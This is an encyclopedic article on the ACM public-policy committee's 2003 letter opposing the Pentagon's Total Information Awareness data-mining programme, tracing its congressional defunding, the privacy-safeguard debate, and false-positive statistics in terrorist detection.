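# The US computing society ACM's 2003 letter on Total Information Awareness

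## What Total Information Awareness was, and what the letter asked for

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a Pentagon research programme in 2002 and 2003 that aimed to find terrorist plots by searching very large collections of records. On 23 January 2003 the US Public Policy Committee (USACM) of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists and computing professionals, wrote about it to the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In its *Letter from ACM Senate Committee on Armed Services Leaders* (2003), USACM doubted that TIA would prevent terrorism, expected people to misuse the data, and recommended an independent review. Congress ended the programme's funding eight months after the letter. Not all computer scientists agreed with USACM, and in mid-2003 the leaders of SIGKDD, ACM's own group for data-mining researchers, defended their field.

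### The programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics complained that US intelligence agencies had held separate clues and failed to connect them. In January 2002, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up an Information Awareness Office to build software that might help agencies make such connections. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes Total Information Awareness (TIA) as the project that joins the tools from the office's other projects into one working prototype.

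John Poindexter ran the office. He was a retired rear admiral, a former national security adviser to Ronald Reagan and a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. Many lawmakers had reservations about him, according to Nextgov's *Senate votes to block TIA system* (2003). In an August 2002 speech, reproduced in the National Academies' *The Total/Terrorist Information Awareness Program*, he said that terrorists planning an attack have to travel, buy things and move money, and that those transactions leave a pattern. The records under discussion included financial, educational, travel, medical, veterinary, housing and communications data, as well as faces, fingerprints, irises and gait, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*.

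DARPA was funding research, and it told Congress that its tests used only synthetic data or intelligence that the government already held lawfully. Critics were concerned about the system the research was meant to produce, which the columnist William Safire described as "computer dossiers on 300 million Americans" (quoted in Taipale's 2003 *Data Mining and Domestic Security*). The research was closer to that system than DARPA's defenders suggested. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, DARPA was already using real data about US persons to try out tools at an Army intelligence site, and a senior Pentagon official expected civilian law enforcement to take over the finished system.

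### The letter and its authors

ACM was founded in 1947 and had about 70,000 members in 2003. It communicated with Washington through USACM, whose mission was to explain computing issues to policymakers, courts and the public. USACM's co-chairs, Barbara Simons and Eugene Spafford, signed the letter "on behalf of USACM". The page for Simons and Spafford (2003), in *Government Technology Surveillance*, lists Simons as ACM's president from 1998 to 2000. Spafford was a computer-security professor at Purdue University. The news site beSpacific overstated the letter's mandate by announcing it as coming on behalf of all 70,000 ACM members.

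The body of the letter has four headings:

- *Security risks*: outsiders breaking into the databases, insiders abusing their access, and identity theft.
- *Privacy risks*: the pooling of data that people had given for other purposes, in a system too secret for them to check.
- *Economic risks*: lost confidence in electronic commerce, conflict with European privacy law, and the cost of identity theft to business and government.
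- *Personal risks*: innocent people whom the system marks as possible terrorists (as many as 3 million a year, on the letter's arithmetic), and people who avoid lawful behaviour for fear of looking suspicious.

Near the end of the letter, Simons and Spafford proposed an alternative. They wrote that governments already had information systems that could help to spot terrorists, but that many of these systems worked badly. They gave the example of a federal firearms computer that had failed to link the bullets from three sniper shootings in September 2002.

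USACM recommended "a rigorous, independent review of these aspects of TIA", including the "technical feasibility and practical reality of the entire program", and offered to help with it. It described research into data mining, data fusion and privacy technology as "needed and welcomed". It did not ask Congress to cancel the programme or withhold its funding.

The idea that the letter asked Congress to stop TIA can be traced to McMullen (2003), in *USACM*, who forwarded the text to several mailing lists that evening under a subject line saying that Congress "should stop" the programme. Simons's own email, which he was passing on, had the neutral heading "A USACM letter on Total Information Awareness". The mistake is understandable, because the letter also held that TIA's surveillance goals "suffer from fundamental flaws" and that research alone could not make such a system viable. If that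 was right, a review had little left to discover, and a DARPA official might reasonably have read the recommendation as polite opposition to the programme.

Nine days earlier, on 14 January, nine organisations, among them the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the conservative Eagle Forum, had written to the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee to demand a halt. Their letter, a copy of which comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2003), said that "Congress should prohibit the development of TIA." ACM did not sign it. As a fallback, the coalition asked for TIA to be put on hold, with no more spending until a list of questions had been answered. Several of those questions cover ground that USACM wanted reviewers to examine, such as whether anyone had evaluated the programme's feasibility and how its error rates would affect innocent people. Unlike the coalition,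 USACM did not ask for spending to stop in the meantime.

Simons and Spafford then published a shorter version as a one-page column in the March 2003 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the society's magazine. The column omits the economic section and the worked example behind the 3 million figure. Lack of space may explain these cuts, but it doesn't explain the changes in wording.

| Point | USACM's letter, January 2003 | Column, March 2003 |
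|---|---|---|
| Will TIA prevent terrorism? | "significant doubts" that it will | concern that it "will fail" to |
| Can anyone build a secure database of this kind? | "unlikely" | likelihood "vanishingly small" |
| More harm than good? | "the potential of" it | "the likelihood of" it |
| Effect on security | "unknown" | "only the appearance" of an increase |

The column kept the call for an independent review but dropped USACM's offer of help and the sentence welcoming data-mining research. ACM members who read the argument only in the magazine therefore saw a harsher and less qualified version than the senators had.

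### From the Wyden amendment to the end of funding

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, acted before USACM did. In *Office of Total Information Awareness*, Wyden (2003) told the Senate on 15 January that he would offer an amendment because the programme was going ahead without congressional oversight or clear guidelines. The text in the Congressional Record's *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003* (2003) cut off research money 60 days after the bill became law unless the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence sent Congress a joint report on TIA's spending, schedule, likely efficacy and effect on civil liberties. The President could waive the cutoff by certifying that the report could not practicably be delivered in time and that stopping the research would endanger national security. The amendment also barred any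 agency from deploying TIA without specific authorisation from Congress, except for military operations abroad and for foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US persons. Wyden said none of this would "kill the program".

On 23 January the Senate adopted the amendment without opposition and attached it to a large spending bill, which passed the same day by 69 votes to 29, according to the *Congressional Record Summary* (2003). The House version had no such limit, so negotiators from the two chambers had to settle the matter. The coalition wrote to the leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee on 30 January and held a press call on 5 February. ACLU (2003) listed Wyden and Simons as the speakers, and named Simons separately from the coalition's members. "The mere gathering of this information is a risk," Simons told reporters, according to Wired. The amendment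 became law on 20 February with small changes, chiefly a deadline of 90 days instead of 60.

DARPA delivered its report on 20 May, the last day allowed. It had renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, saying the old name had made some people think of dossiers on US citizens. In the report, DARPA proposed no changes to existing law and promised accuracy tests, audit trails and legal reviews before any agency used the tools. In June, *Wyden Questions Defense Department in Response to “Total Information” Report* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2003) published a letter from Senator Wyden telling DARPA that he remained "very deeply concerned" that the technology would sift private information about Americans.

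In July, the Senate's defence spending bill for 2004 barred all research money for TIA, whereas Wyden's law had only attached conditions to it. CBS News' *Senate Targets DoD Spy Program* attributed the tougher language to Daniel Inouye, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, with tacit approval from its Republican chairman, Ted Stevens. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the White House asked the Senate to remove the ban. The Senate kept it and passed the bill by 95 votes to 0.

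House and Senate negotiators adopted the Senate's position in September. Section 8131 of the final act barred the use of any federal funds for TIA or a successor programme (*Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, Congressional Record, 2003). The negotiators directed that the Information Awareness Office "be terminated immediately", but let DARPA keep a few of the office's projects, those on disease surveillance, wargaming and automatic translation.

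The same section made a large exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which were described in a classified annex and funded through the intelligence budget. Agencies could deploy those tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. The National Academies, relying on later reporting by the *National Journal*, recount that much of TIA's research moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency, under new project names and often on the same contracts.

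### How much the letter changed

The January letter came before the September defunding, but the dates do not support the idea that it led to the Wyden amendment. Wyden had announced the amendment eight days before USACM wrote, and its text, including the demand for an assessment of efficacy, was in print by 17 January. At about half past two on 23 January, Washington time, Simons told the journalist Declan McCullagh that the letter was going out that day. Shortly after eight that evening, McCullagh (2003) reported the Senate's vote in *Senate slaps limits on Poindexter's data-mining plan*.

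ACM also sent the letter to senators on the wrong committee for influencing the amendment. The Armed Services Committee oversees the Pentagon, but the amendment was attached to a spending bill, which the Appropriations Committee handles. Of the two senators who received the letter, Carl Levin was already a cosponsor of the amendment, and there is no sign that the other, the committee's chairman John Warner, changed his mind. *Letter to Senators Warner and Allen and Representative Moran* (Landrith, 2003) includes the reply that Landrith, a constituent, received from Warner on 10 February. Warner shared the general worry about privacy, but blamed "misleading reports" for many assumptions about TIA and repeated that it was a research programme that used no commercial databases. Wyden's account of the new law, *Surveillance Program Tramples Rights* (Roll Call, 2003), credits eight fellow senators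 by name and does not mention ACM.

The evidence that the letter had influence is stronger after January. Simons joined the February press call as a technical critic from outside the coalition, when the negotiators could still have dropped the amendment. In March the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members of Congress, cited the letter twice in its report on TIA and used the figure of 3 million false alarms a year. It also built its own worked example with the help of an unnamed ACM member. The report put USACM's argument about errors in front of congressional staff four months before the Senate voted to end the research. In a speech on 13 May, *Intelligence Authorization*, Wyden (2003) warned that TIA would open private records to "tens of thousands of bureaucrats". The letter had used the same phrase, "tens of thousands", for the administrators, police and intelligence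 staff with access. Wyden may have taken the number from Simons, though it is round enough that he could have chosen it independently.

None of this shows that the letter changed any votes in July. Other possible explanations include Poindexter's reputation and the separate uproar, mentioned in EFF's extract from *The New York Times*, over his office's plan for a market in terrorism futures. The lawyer Stewart Baker blamed an overreaction about civil liberties. In Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003), he said that Democrats had supplied "the noise" and Republicans "the votes".

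USACM did not get what it had asked for either. The report that Wyden's law required was not independent, because it came from the departments responsible for the programme and from its likely users. The inspector general of the Department of Defense examined TIA at the request of three senators, but he looked at whether its developers had built in safeguards, and his report appeared after Congress had cut off the money. On whether the technology worked, the National Academies later noted that no results from any evaluation of TIA had become public.

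## Could the data be kept safe from theft and abuse?

The letter's first arguments, on security and privacy, don't depend on how well the software worked, because a theft or leak of personal records would do harm whether or not TIA found a terrorist.

### The letter's case

In the copy that McMullen forwarded, Simons and Spafford wrote that a store of financial, medical, educational, telephone and travel records would give hackers, criminals and terrorists a new target. They doubted that anyone could build, pay for and safely run such a large store, "whether centralized or distributed", even after significant advances in research.

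They were just as worried about authorised users. With tens of thousands of them, the data would be safe only if every one could be trusted, which no technology can guarantee. One user with a grudge, or swayed by greed or blackmail, could do great harm. The letter gives no source for "tens of thousands", but the number is plausible, since DARPA later listed nine organisations that were testing the tools or planned to, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA).

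The letter gave the example of a help-desk employee who had abused his access to passwords to steal and sell information on more than 30,000 people over three years. It did not name him, but the details match Philip Cummings, whose arrest the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York had announced two months earlier. According to prosecutors, Cummings worked for a Long Island company whose software let lenders pull credit reports from the three big credit bureaus. He left around March 2000, but the scheme continued for more than two years using the lenders' passwords, and when one stopped working he supplied another. Buyers paid up to $60 a report. The gang used the codes of one Ford Motor Credit branch for about ten months to download some 15,000 reports, and Ford found out only when it reviewed its bills and consumers complained. Cummings pleaded guilty in 2004, as the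 U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *U.S. Announces Guilty Plea in Largest Identity Theft Case in Nation's History* (2004).

The case supports the letter's point about insiders, but closer checks on who was using the codes would probably have stopped the gang much sooner. Simons and Spafford also imagined terrorists using stolen identities to pass as trusted citizens with security clearances. They gave no example of this, and Cummings's customers wanted money.

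Simons and Spafford began their privacy argument with the Code of Fair Information Practices, which a federal committee drew up in 1973 and which underlies the Privacy Act of 1974. The code bans secret databases and requires fairness, accountability and due process for the people in the files. TIA would pool data that people had given for other purposes, without their knowledge or consent, and its secrecy would stop them from checking that their records were accurate. Anyone who improperly obtained a file could harass or blackmail its subject, and so could an agency that misused its authority. Simons and Spafford also expected ordinary people to avoid lawful behaviour for fear of looking "Un-American". They cited no evidence for this effect, which would be hard to measure, but it could occur without any theft or abuse if people believed they were being watched.

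Simons and Spafford also argued that TIA could cost American companies business. They wrote that online commerce depends on customers' confidence in their privacy, and that most foreigners would object to the US government seeing their records. They added that European data-protection law might forbid a US company's European subsidiary from running the parent's systems, and that companies might have to keep a second, expensive set of records for customers abroad. Identity theft already cost billions of dollars, and a larger store of personal data could increase those losses. Most of this is conjecture, and the letter names none of the research it relies on. However, DARPA did not answer the concerns about foreign customers. EDRi (2003), a European network of digital-rights groups, noted that DARPA's report to Congress discussed only the privacy of US citizens.

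### The reply: build the safeguards in

Kim Taipale, a lawyer who ran a technology-policy centre, cited the letter in his law review article and tried to answer it. He agreed that people could misuse more powerful tools but, quoting two policy analysts, wrote that to reject a technology for that reason is "to despair of technological change and improvement". He argued that the right software would allow the usual checks, such as warrants, oversight by judges and audits, to apply to a new kind of search, though he did not claim that software could protect privacy by itself.

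DARPA was already paying for some of this research. Its Genisys project aimed to let an analyst query many separate databases as if they were one, without moving the records. A companion project, Genisys Privacy Protection, was to control what those queries returned. The contractor was PARC, the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, and Route Fifty's *Cyber Eye* (2003) put the contract at $3.5 million. PARC was designing a "privacy appliance", a tamper-resistant device that would sit between the analyst and the data and enforce the rules.

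Taipale gives an example of how the parts would work together. An analyst who has studied several known terrorists wants to know whether anyone else has bought chemicals in bulk and rented a truck.

1. The analyst logs in with strong credentials. The system records who is asking and under what legal authority.
2. A software agent carries the query to each database. It has to prove to the owner's server that it has the authority it claims and will do only what it says, a technique called proof-carrying code. The server can refuse.
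3. The system looks for customers who appear in both the chemical and the truck records, without showing anyone their names. One way is a one-way hash function, which turns a name into a string of characters. The same name always gives the same string, so matching strings point to the same customer.
4. The analyst learns whether the pattern exists, but not whose it is. Any data that comes back carries a label, for example that it concerns a US citizen or came from a medical file, and later software has to follow the rules for that label.
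5. The privacy appliance keeps count of what the analyst has learned, because several harmless answers can together identify someone. Past a set "knowledge threshold" it stops answering.
6. To see names, the analyst has to justify the request to someone else. Taipale wanted a judge to decide before anyone lost their anonymity.
7. Every step goes into tamper-proof logs, which outside overseers and the database owners can hold. Other software searches the logs for unusual behaviour.

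Taipale and DARPA called steps 4 to 6 selective revelation. Taipale also drew on work by the computer scientist David Jensen suggesting that searching in stages would require less data overall.

He preferred separate databases because a central one would give attackers a single target and put one agency in control. With separate databases, each owner keeps its own access rules and log. He admitted that each owner would also learn whom the government is asking about, which could alert a suspect or expose an innocent person.

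### Do the safeguards answer the letter?

Simons and Spafford had already ruled out the first of these defences with the words "centralized or distributed", though they didn't explain why distribution would fail. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gave a reason in its *Review of May 20 Report on Total Information Awareness* (2003), which asked what difference it made that there was no central database if Genisys made many databases behave like one. Taipale replied that the difference was fundamental, because each database's owner becomes a checkpoint where the law can apply.

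Taipale is right that a thief who breaks into one database gets only that one, but a thief with a valid login gets whatever the login can reach. Cummings could get credit reports without breaking in, because three separate bureaus, each with its own controls and billing records, sent reports to anyone who had the right codes. DARPA conceded that scattered records have a "practical obscurity" that TIA's search tools could eliminate.

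The hashing step is weaker than Taipale suggested when he repeated the comparison of a hash to a sausage, which nobody can turn back into a pig. A US Social Security number has nine digits, so a computer can hash all billion possibilities and look up the matches. Designers can prevent this by adding a secret key, but the protection then depends on whoever holds the key.

The National Academies found a larger gap in 2008. Releasing data safely from each of two databases does not guarantee privacy once someone merges the results. PARC's researchers knew this and planned an extra appliance for the combined data. But the National Academies added that no such tool addresses what happens after an authorised user requests and receives fully linked files.

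EFF also complained that DARPA had given no information about how well the safeguards would work. The budget and schedule suggest that the safeguards were not the priority. DARPA planned to spend $3.9 million on Genisys Privacy Protection in 2003, about 3 per cent of the $140 million that EFF counted across all the TIA programmes. It expected to have virtual databases "with no practical size limit" by late 2005 and software for automatic audits a year later, though the complete prototype was not due until 2007. Work on the appliance stopped when Congress cut the money, which was one of Taipale's reasons for opposing the cut. No prototype became public.

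No test could have settled the letter's other objection, that "by definition surveillance compromises privacy". Taken literally, it makes every safeguard irrelevant, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's statement that research on privacy technology is welcome. The objection still holds in a more modest form, which is that even in Taipale's design, the system searches everyone's records before anyone is under suspicion. He thought this did little harm as long as nobody saw the names, whereas Simons and Spafford counted the search itself as a harm. Better engineering would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about values.

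The safeguards also differ in whom they would stop.

| Safeguard | Outside thief | Dishonest insider | Agency misusing its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | No single store to steal, but a stolen login may reach many | Several owners hold logs | Useful only if owners can refuse |
| Strong credentials | The main defence | Little use, since the insider has valid ones | None, since the agency issues them |
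| Selective revelation | Hides names at first | A second person must approve | Useful only if that person is independent |
| Audit logs | May reveal a theft afterwards | The main defence, if someone reads them | Useful only if outsiders hold them |

The last column is the weakest. DARPA named three main privacy issues: aggregation of data, unauthorised access and unauthorised use. EFF noticed that authorised use was not among them. DARPA said that "some appropriate oversight authority" would control the appliance, but not which one. Taipale answered the charge of lip service by arguing that agencies need such technology themselves, because they won't share records unless they can protect their sources. That is a good reason to expect strong logins and careful labelling, but it gives an agency no reason to accept a judge or outside auditor who can refuse its requests.

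### Later breaches and misuse

The best-known theft by outsiders is the breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, which became public in 2015. It affected 20 million people, according to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026). The breach supports ACM's doubt that the government could protect a large store of sensitive records. It does not show that TIA would have made such thefts worse, since the thieves needed no system linking OPM to other agencies. It also gives little support to Taipale's case, because in a distributed design OPM would have been one of the local owners, still responsible for guarding its own data.

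In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) reported 12 substantiated cases since the start of 2003 in which an insider had deliberately misused the agency's interception systems. Most involved spouses, lovers or former lovers. In one case from 2004, the software blocked a man's query on his home telephone number because it concerned a US person, as Taipale hoped such software would. He could still look up his foreign girlfriend's number, and the agency learned of this only in 2011, when he admitted it before a polygraph test.

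Audits exposed four of the 12 cases. The quickest to be caught was a member of the military who searched for six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access. Reviewers noticed four days later. Five other cases came out through confessions or polygraph tests. Another came to light because a woman suspected the man she was sleeping with was listening to her calls. He had been collecting women's phone conversations for about five years. Seven of the nine civilians resigned or retired before the agency disciplined them, which weakens the deterrent Taipale was counting on.

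Twelve is small for an agency of the NSA's size, but it includes only the people who were caught. All four audit cases date from 2005 or later, so monitoring may have improved. The record supports both Taipale's view that logs catch some offenders and the argument in the letter that logs cannot make thousands of people trustworthy.

The disputes of 2025 and 2026 over federal records concern the third threat, an agency misusing its own authority. On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos", which directed agencies to consolidate their data. In an ACLU paper, *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, Venzke (2025) granted that sharing data can bring benefits but warned of surveillance, misuse and breaches. The security expert Bruce Schneier gave Congress a similar warning in his *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform*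 (2025), arguing that keeping records in many separate stores limits what both the government and attackers can do with them. Taipale also wanted separate stores, but he thought software could connect them for a single query without losing the protection.

In October 2026 a federal judge, Denise Cote, ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had broken the Privacy Act by opening its personnel records to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. According to SC Media, she found that 20 people had received administrator-level access without the required privacy training and without limits matched to their tasks. OPM has since tightened its procedures. Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs were still trying to get any copies deleted. Unlawful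 access does not prove that any of the 20 stole or leaked data. However, strong credentials do not protect records if the agency itself issues them improperly, and any copies are hard to recover after a later ruling.

Another ruling, in June 2026, concerned SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system that the government had expanded so that states could check registered voters' citizenship. *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (Swenson and Hussein, 2026) reported that Judge Sparkle Sooknanan declared the expanded system unlawful because Congress had expressly forbidden the government to centralise Americans' personal data in this way. She wrote that agencies had "haphazardly combined and repurposed" private information, including citizenship data they knew to be unreliable, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge blocks Trump administration's database of Americans' private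 information* (2026). The department's general counsel responded that the left was fighting to stop the government from solving a real problem.

SAVE checks citizenship and does not search for suspicious patterns, so the ruling is not evidence of whether TIA would have worked. But the case does match the letter's warning about pooling data that agencies had collected for other purposes. No hacker or rogue employee was involved, and even a perfect audit log would have shown authorised users running authorised searches. The legal restraint came from a statute and a judge, which fits Taipale's view that technology should serve legal controls. By then, at least 25 states had used the system, which had scanned at least 67 million voter registrations.

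## How many innocent people would be flagged?

TIA would have flagged some innocent people by mistake even if every official had been honest and every database secure. Statisticians call these errors false positives.

### The letter's arithmetic

USACM imagined a system that was 99.9 per cent accurate, which Simons and Spafford thought nobody could achieve in practice. It would wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of innocent people. The United States had about 290 million residents, so checking everyone once would wrongly flag about 290,000. Monthly checks would produce about 3.5 million false positives a year, which the letter rounded to "as many as 3 million".

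The letter did not estimate how many terrorists the system would catch. That number depends on the base rate, the share of the population who are terrorists. If there were 1,000 terrorists in the country and the system caught nearly all of them, one monthly run would flag about 290 innocent people for each terrorist. With a tenth of the error rate, it would still flag about 29. In his Senate testimony, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) agreed that even a highly accurate test for something so rare "is likely to produce mostly false positives". His example assumed 3,000 terrorists and produced about 100 false positives for each.

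Whether such a ratio is tolerable depends on the consequences of a mistake. Schneier, in *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006), compared terrorism with credit-card fraud. Thieves use about 1 per cent of American cards each year, and the card company can resolve a false alarm with a phone call. A false terrorism lead takes up investigators' time and exposes an innocent person's private life. Schneier also calculated the number of false alarms for events instead of people. With a trillion calls, purchases and emails a year and ten real plots, an error rate of one in a million would produce 2,750 false alarms a day. A reader objected that he had counted cards in one case and events in the other, which exaggerates the contrast.

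### Jensen's reply

The most detailed technical answer to the letter was *Information Awareness*, a paper by three computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, for SIGKDD's conference in August 2003. The paper quoted the letter's example at length, along with a *Scientific American* editorial that assumed 1,000 terrorists and a 99 per cent success rate and calculated that there would be 2.8 million innocent suspects.

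In a footnote, they objected to how the letter turned a monthly figure into a yearly one. The yearly total assumes that each month's errors fall mostly on different people. But someone whose travel or purchases look odd in March will probably look odd in April too. If the system flags the same people each month, the yearly total stays near 290,000, so the letter's figure could be about ten times too high.

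This correction is sound, but it doesn't make the errors easier to deal with. If the errors were independent, an agency could wait for a second flag, because only about 290 innocent people would be flagged two months in a row, along with nearly all the terrorists. If the errors persist, fewer innocent people are flagged over a year, but the same 290,000 are flagged every month, so waiting doesn't clear any of them.

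The paper's main objection was that critics had assumed an unrealistically crude system, one that treated each person's record as unconnected to anyone else's, gave only a yes or no for each person, and analyzed the data once. Jensen and his colleagues proposed using the links between people, giving each person a score so that officials can choose a threshold (a ranking classifier), and using the results of one pass in the next. They tested the combination in a simulation.

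1. They created 1,000 clusters of five people, standing for families, social groups or terrorist cells. In 2 per cent of the clusters, everyone was a terrorist. That makes 100 terrorists among 5,000 people.
2. They gave each person four links to others, which could represent phone calls or payments. Each link had a 50 per cent chance of staying inside the cluster.
3. In the first pass, each person received a suspicion score drawn at random from a bell curve. The terrorists' curve sat 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, so the two overlapped a good deal.
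4. In the second pass, the program replaced each score with the average of that person's score and the scores of everyone linked to them.

Averaging helps because an innocent person whose score is high by chance mostly has innocent neighbours with ordinary scores, while a terrorist with a low score has other terrorists nearby. For any given share of innocent people flagged, the second pass caught more of the terrorists than the first. The gain grew as more of the links stayed inside the clusters.

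Jensen and his colleagues also tried a version that collected less data. They began with basic facts about everyone, selected the 2 per cent with the highest scores, and gathered those people's links, then their contacts' links. Accuracy fell, but the program needed complete records on only about 10 per cent of the population. Ten per cent of the US population was still 29 million people, however, and the first stage covered everybody.

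DARPA helped pay for the work, but the paper does not promote TIA. It describes its own model as "still quite naive" and says the results cannot prove that any proposed system would work. It also says the method gives almost no advantage against terrorists who have no contact with other terrorists.

### What the improvement is worth when terrorists are rare

In the simulation, one person in 50 was a terrorist. Jensen and colleagues themselves wrote that even extremely high estimates put the real figure below one in 10,000, and 1,000 terrorists among 290 million people is one in 290,000. Their graphs don't show this difference because they plot the share of terrorists caught against the share of innocent people flagged, and neither share indicates how many innocent people there are for each terrorist.

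The table below is the author's own calculation. It keeps the paper's bell curves but assumes 1,000 terrorists, in cells of five, among 290 million people. The averaged scores are a best case because they assume the program averages exactly the five members of each cell. The paper's second pass could not do as well, because half the links led outside the cell and brought in ordinary people's scores.

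| Innocent people flagged in one run | Terrorists found, one pass | Terrorists found, averaged scores | Innocent people per terrorist found, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (0.1%) | about 56 | about 600 | 480 |
| 2,900 (0.001%) | about 3 | about 180 | 16 |
| 290 (0.0001%) | fewer than 1 | about 80 | 4 |

At the letter's error rate, a single pass catches about 6 per cent of the terrorists, and perfect averaging catches about 60 per cent. Even with perfect averaging, the system flags about 480 innocent people for each terrorist it finds. The ratio in the first example was lower, at 290, because that imaginary system caught nearly every terrorist.

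The lower rows support Jensen's argument for ranking. An agency can raise the threshold and accept that it will miss most terrorists. A list of 370 names that included 80 terrorists would be very valuable, even if it missed another 920.

But such a list depends on the program's errors about the members of a group being independent. The paper calls this assumption "almost certainly false" for many cases. Relatives and colleagues tend to share habits, so if the program is wrong about one of them, it is likely to be wrong about the others. If the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the share of terrorists caught at the letter's error rate falls from 60 per cent to about 12 per cent, and the shortest list contains two or three terrorists instead of 80. The calculation also assumes that innocent people's scores follow a bell curve out to one in a million, but real populations usually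 have more outliers than a bell curve predicts.

### Suspects, tips and coins

Taipale thought the complaint about false positives was "trite". He wrote that every investigation starts with more suspects than culprits, citing the rules of the board game Clue, and that the detective's job is to narrow them down. For him, the important question was whether software could shrink the pool enough for ordinary police work to find the culprits before an attack.

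In *Can Total Information Awareness work* (2002), the data-mining researcher Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro gave an example that supports him: police in the Washington sniper case had received over 20,000 tips and only 7 good leads. That is nearly 2,900 tips for each good lead, a far worse ratio than 290 to one.

The comparison has limits. The police were looking for a particular killer, could test each tip against known shootings, and could stop after an arrest. A monthly screen of the population has no such end point and may run when there is no plot to find. The volume is also much greater. Even at one hour per person, which is little time to establish that someone is not a terrorist, checking 290,000 people a month would occupy about 1,800 full-time investigators.

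In his 2007 testimony, Taipale answered that real systems work in stages. A cheap first screen removes most people, and only those who remain face a more expensive and intrusive one. He cited research on model systems in which staging greatly reduced false positives and missed almost no terrorists, but conceded that nobody yet knew whether the costs would be acceptable in real use. Staging helps only if each new stage brings evidence that distinguishes terrorists from innocent people with similar habits.

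ACM had also asked in its letter whether any level of false positives was acceptable, "and Constitutional". Taipale pointed to a 1971 case, *United States v. Lopez*, in which a federal court approved a behavioural profile for spotting hijackers although 94 per cent of the people searched because of it were unarmed. So a high error rate does not in itself rule out a search. But that is about 16 unarmed people for each armed one, and a search before boarding is brief. The case is a weak precedent for flagging 290 or 480 innocent people per terrorist, especially if officials then go through their bank and medical records.

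Piatetsky-Shapiro's main argument, published six weeks before the letter, was that enough data can overcome a low base rate. In his example, one of 1,000 coins comes up heads a quarter of the time instead of half. One toss of each coin reveals nothing. After 30 tosses each, about 100 coins have 11 heads or fewer, including the crooked one. After 300 tosses, a cutoff of 110 heads isolates the crooked coin with a probability above 99 per cent. The method also works with 300 million honest coins and 19 crooked ones, the number of hijackers on 11 September. With 300 tosses it leaves about 2,000 coins, and with 600 it probably isolates the crooked ones.

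The mathematics is right, and it shows that a low base rate alone does not make detection impossible. Piatetsky-Shapiro also acknowledged that no system could find one terrorist who did one slightly suspicious thing. In *Comments on Total Information Awareness*, Adam Lynton (2003), a reader who liked the example, doubted that the usual statistical standards would be strict enough. They tolerate a false-positive rate of 1 to 5 per cent, which would wrongly flag at least 3 million people in a population of 300 million. He added that someone would always have to check whether a candidate was a terrorist.

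The bigger weakness of the coin argument is that innocent people, unlike honest coins, differ from one another. Suppose that one innocent person in 10,000 has habits that match the terrorist pattern, such as a farmer who buys fertiliser and rents trucks. That makes 30,000 people, and more data on the same habits will not separate them from the terrorists. The coin argument also works only if each toss is independent, but Jensen says in a footnote that the system will probably make the same mistakes about the same people month after month, so the two arguments undermine each other.

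Collecting more kinds of data can even increase the number of innocent people flagged. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), which also examined TIA's privacy tools, explains that the more characteristics a program considers together, the more likely it is that any given person's combination looks unusual. Ordinary people travel to new places, make large withdrawals and phone strangers, so a search for unusual behavior will mostly flag them.

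### Terrorists who act normally

The letter predicted that terrorists would "go to great lengths" to make their behaviour statistically normal. If they succeed, the system catches fewer of them but flags just as many innocent people, so a larger share of the people it flags are innocent.

Jensen and colleagues conceded that terrorists could avoid calling or paying each other, create misleading links to outsiders, or use false identities so that fewer links lead to any one name. Each tactic weakens the connections that the researchers' second pass relies on.

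Taipale replied that evasion forces terrorists to take extra steps, each of which is a chance to make a mistake, and that the evasion may itself be visible. In Northern Ireland, he said, British forces running a roadblock would often watch the side roads to see who turned off. He also compared the objection to arguing against locks because burglars can pick them.

He is right that an imperfect obstacle can be worth having. But the roadblock is a less convincing model for a database, because few drivers turn off just before a checkpoint, while millions of people pay in cash or rarely use the phone. In an illustrative case from the National Research Council, analysts conclude that terrorists could buy large amounts of ammonium nitrate without leaving a trail if they paid cash and spread the purchases over time and place.

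The council's committee did expect some patterns to be hard to hide, and thought the chances of detecting an attack depended on its size. A small shooting needs so little preparation that its traces disappear among innocent activity. A nuclear plot needs much more preparation, but the people capable of it would be careful. The committee thought data mining might be most useful against attacks in between, such as car and truck bombs.

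### What experience has shown

The National Research Council summarised a population-wide search that German police tried after 11 September. The police built a profile from what they knew of the hijackers: men aged 18 to 40, current or former students, Muslim, living legally in Germany and from one of 26 countries. A search of university and residents' registers produced about 32,000 matches. The police compared these with a list of some 4 million people who had relevant skills or access to possible targets, such as pilots and power-station workers. That left 1,689 potential "sleepers". After a year of investigation, the police had not identified any actual sleepers. Seven men they arrested on suspicion of belonging to a terrorist cell in Hamburg did not fit the profile.

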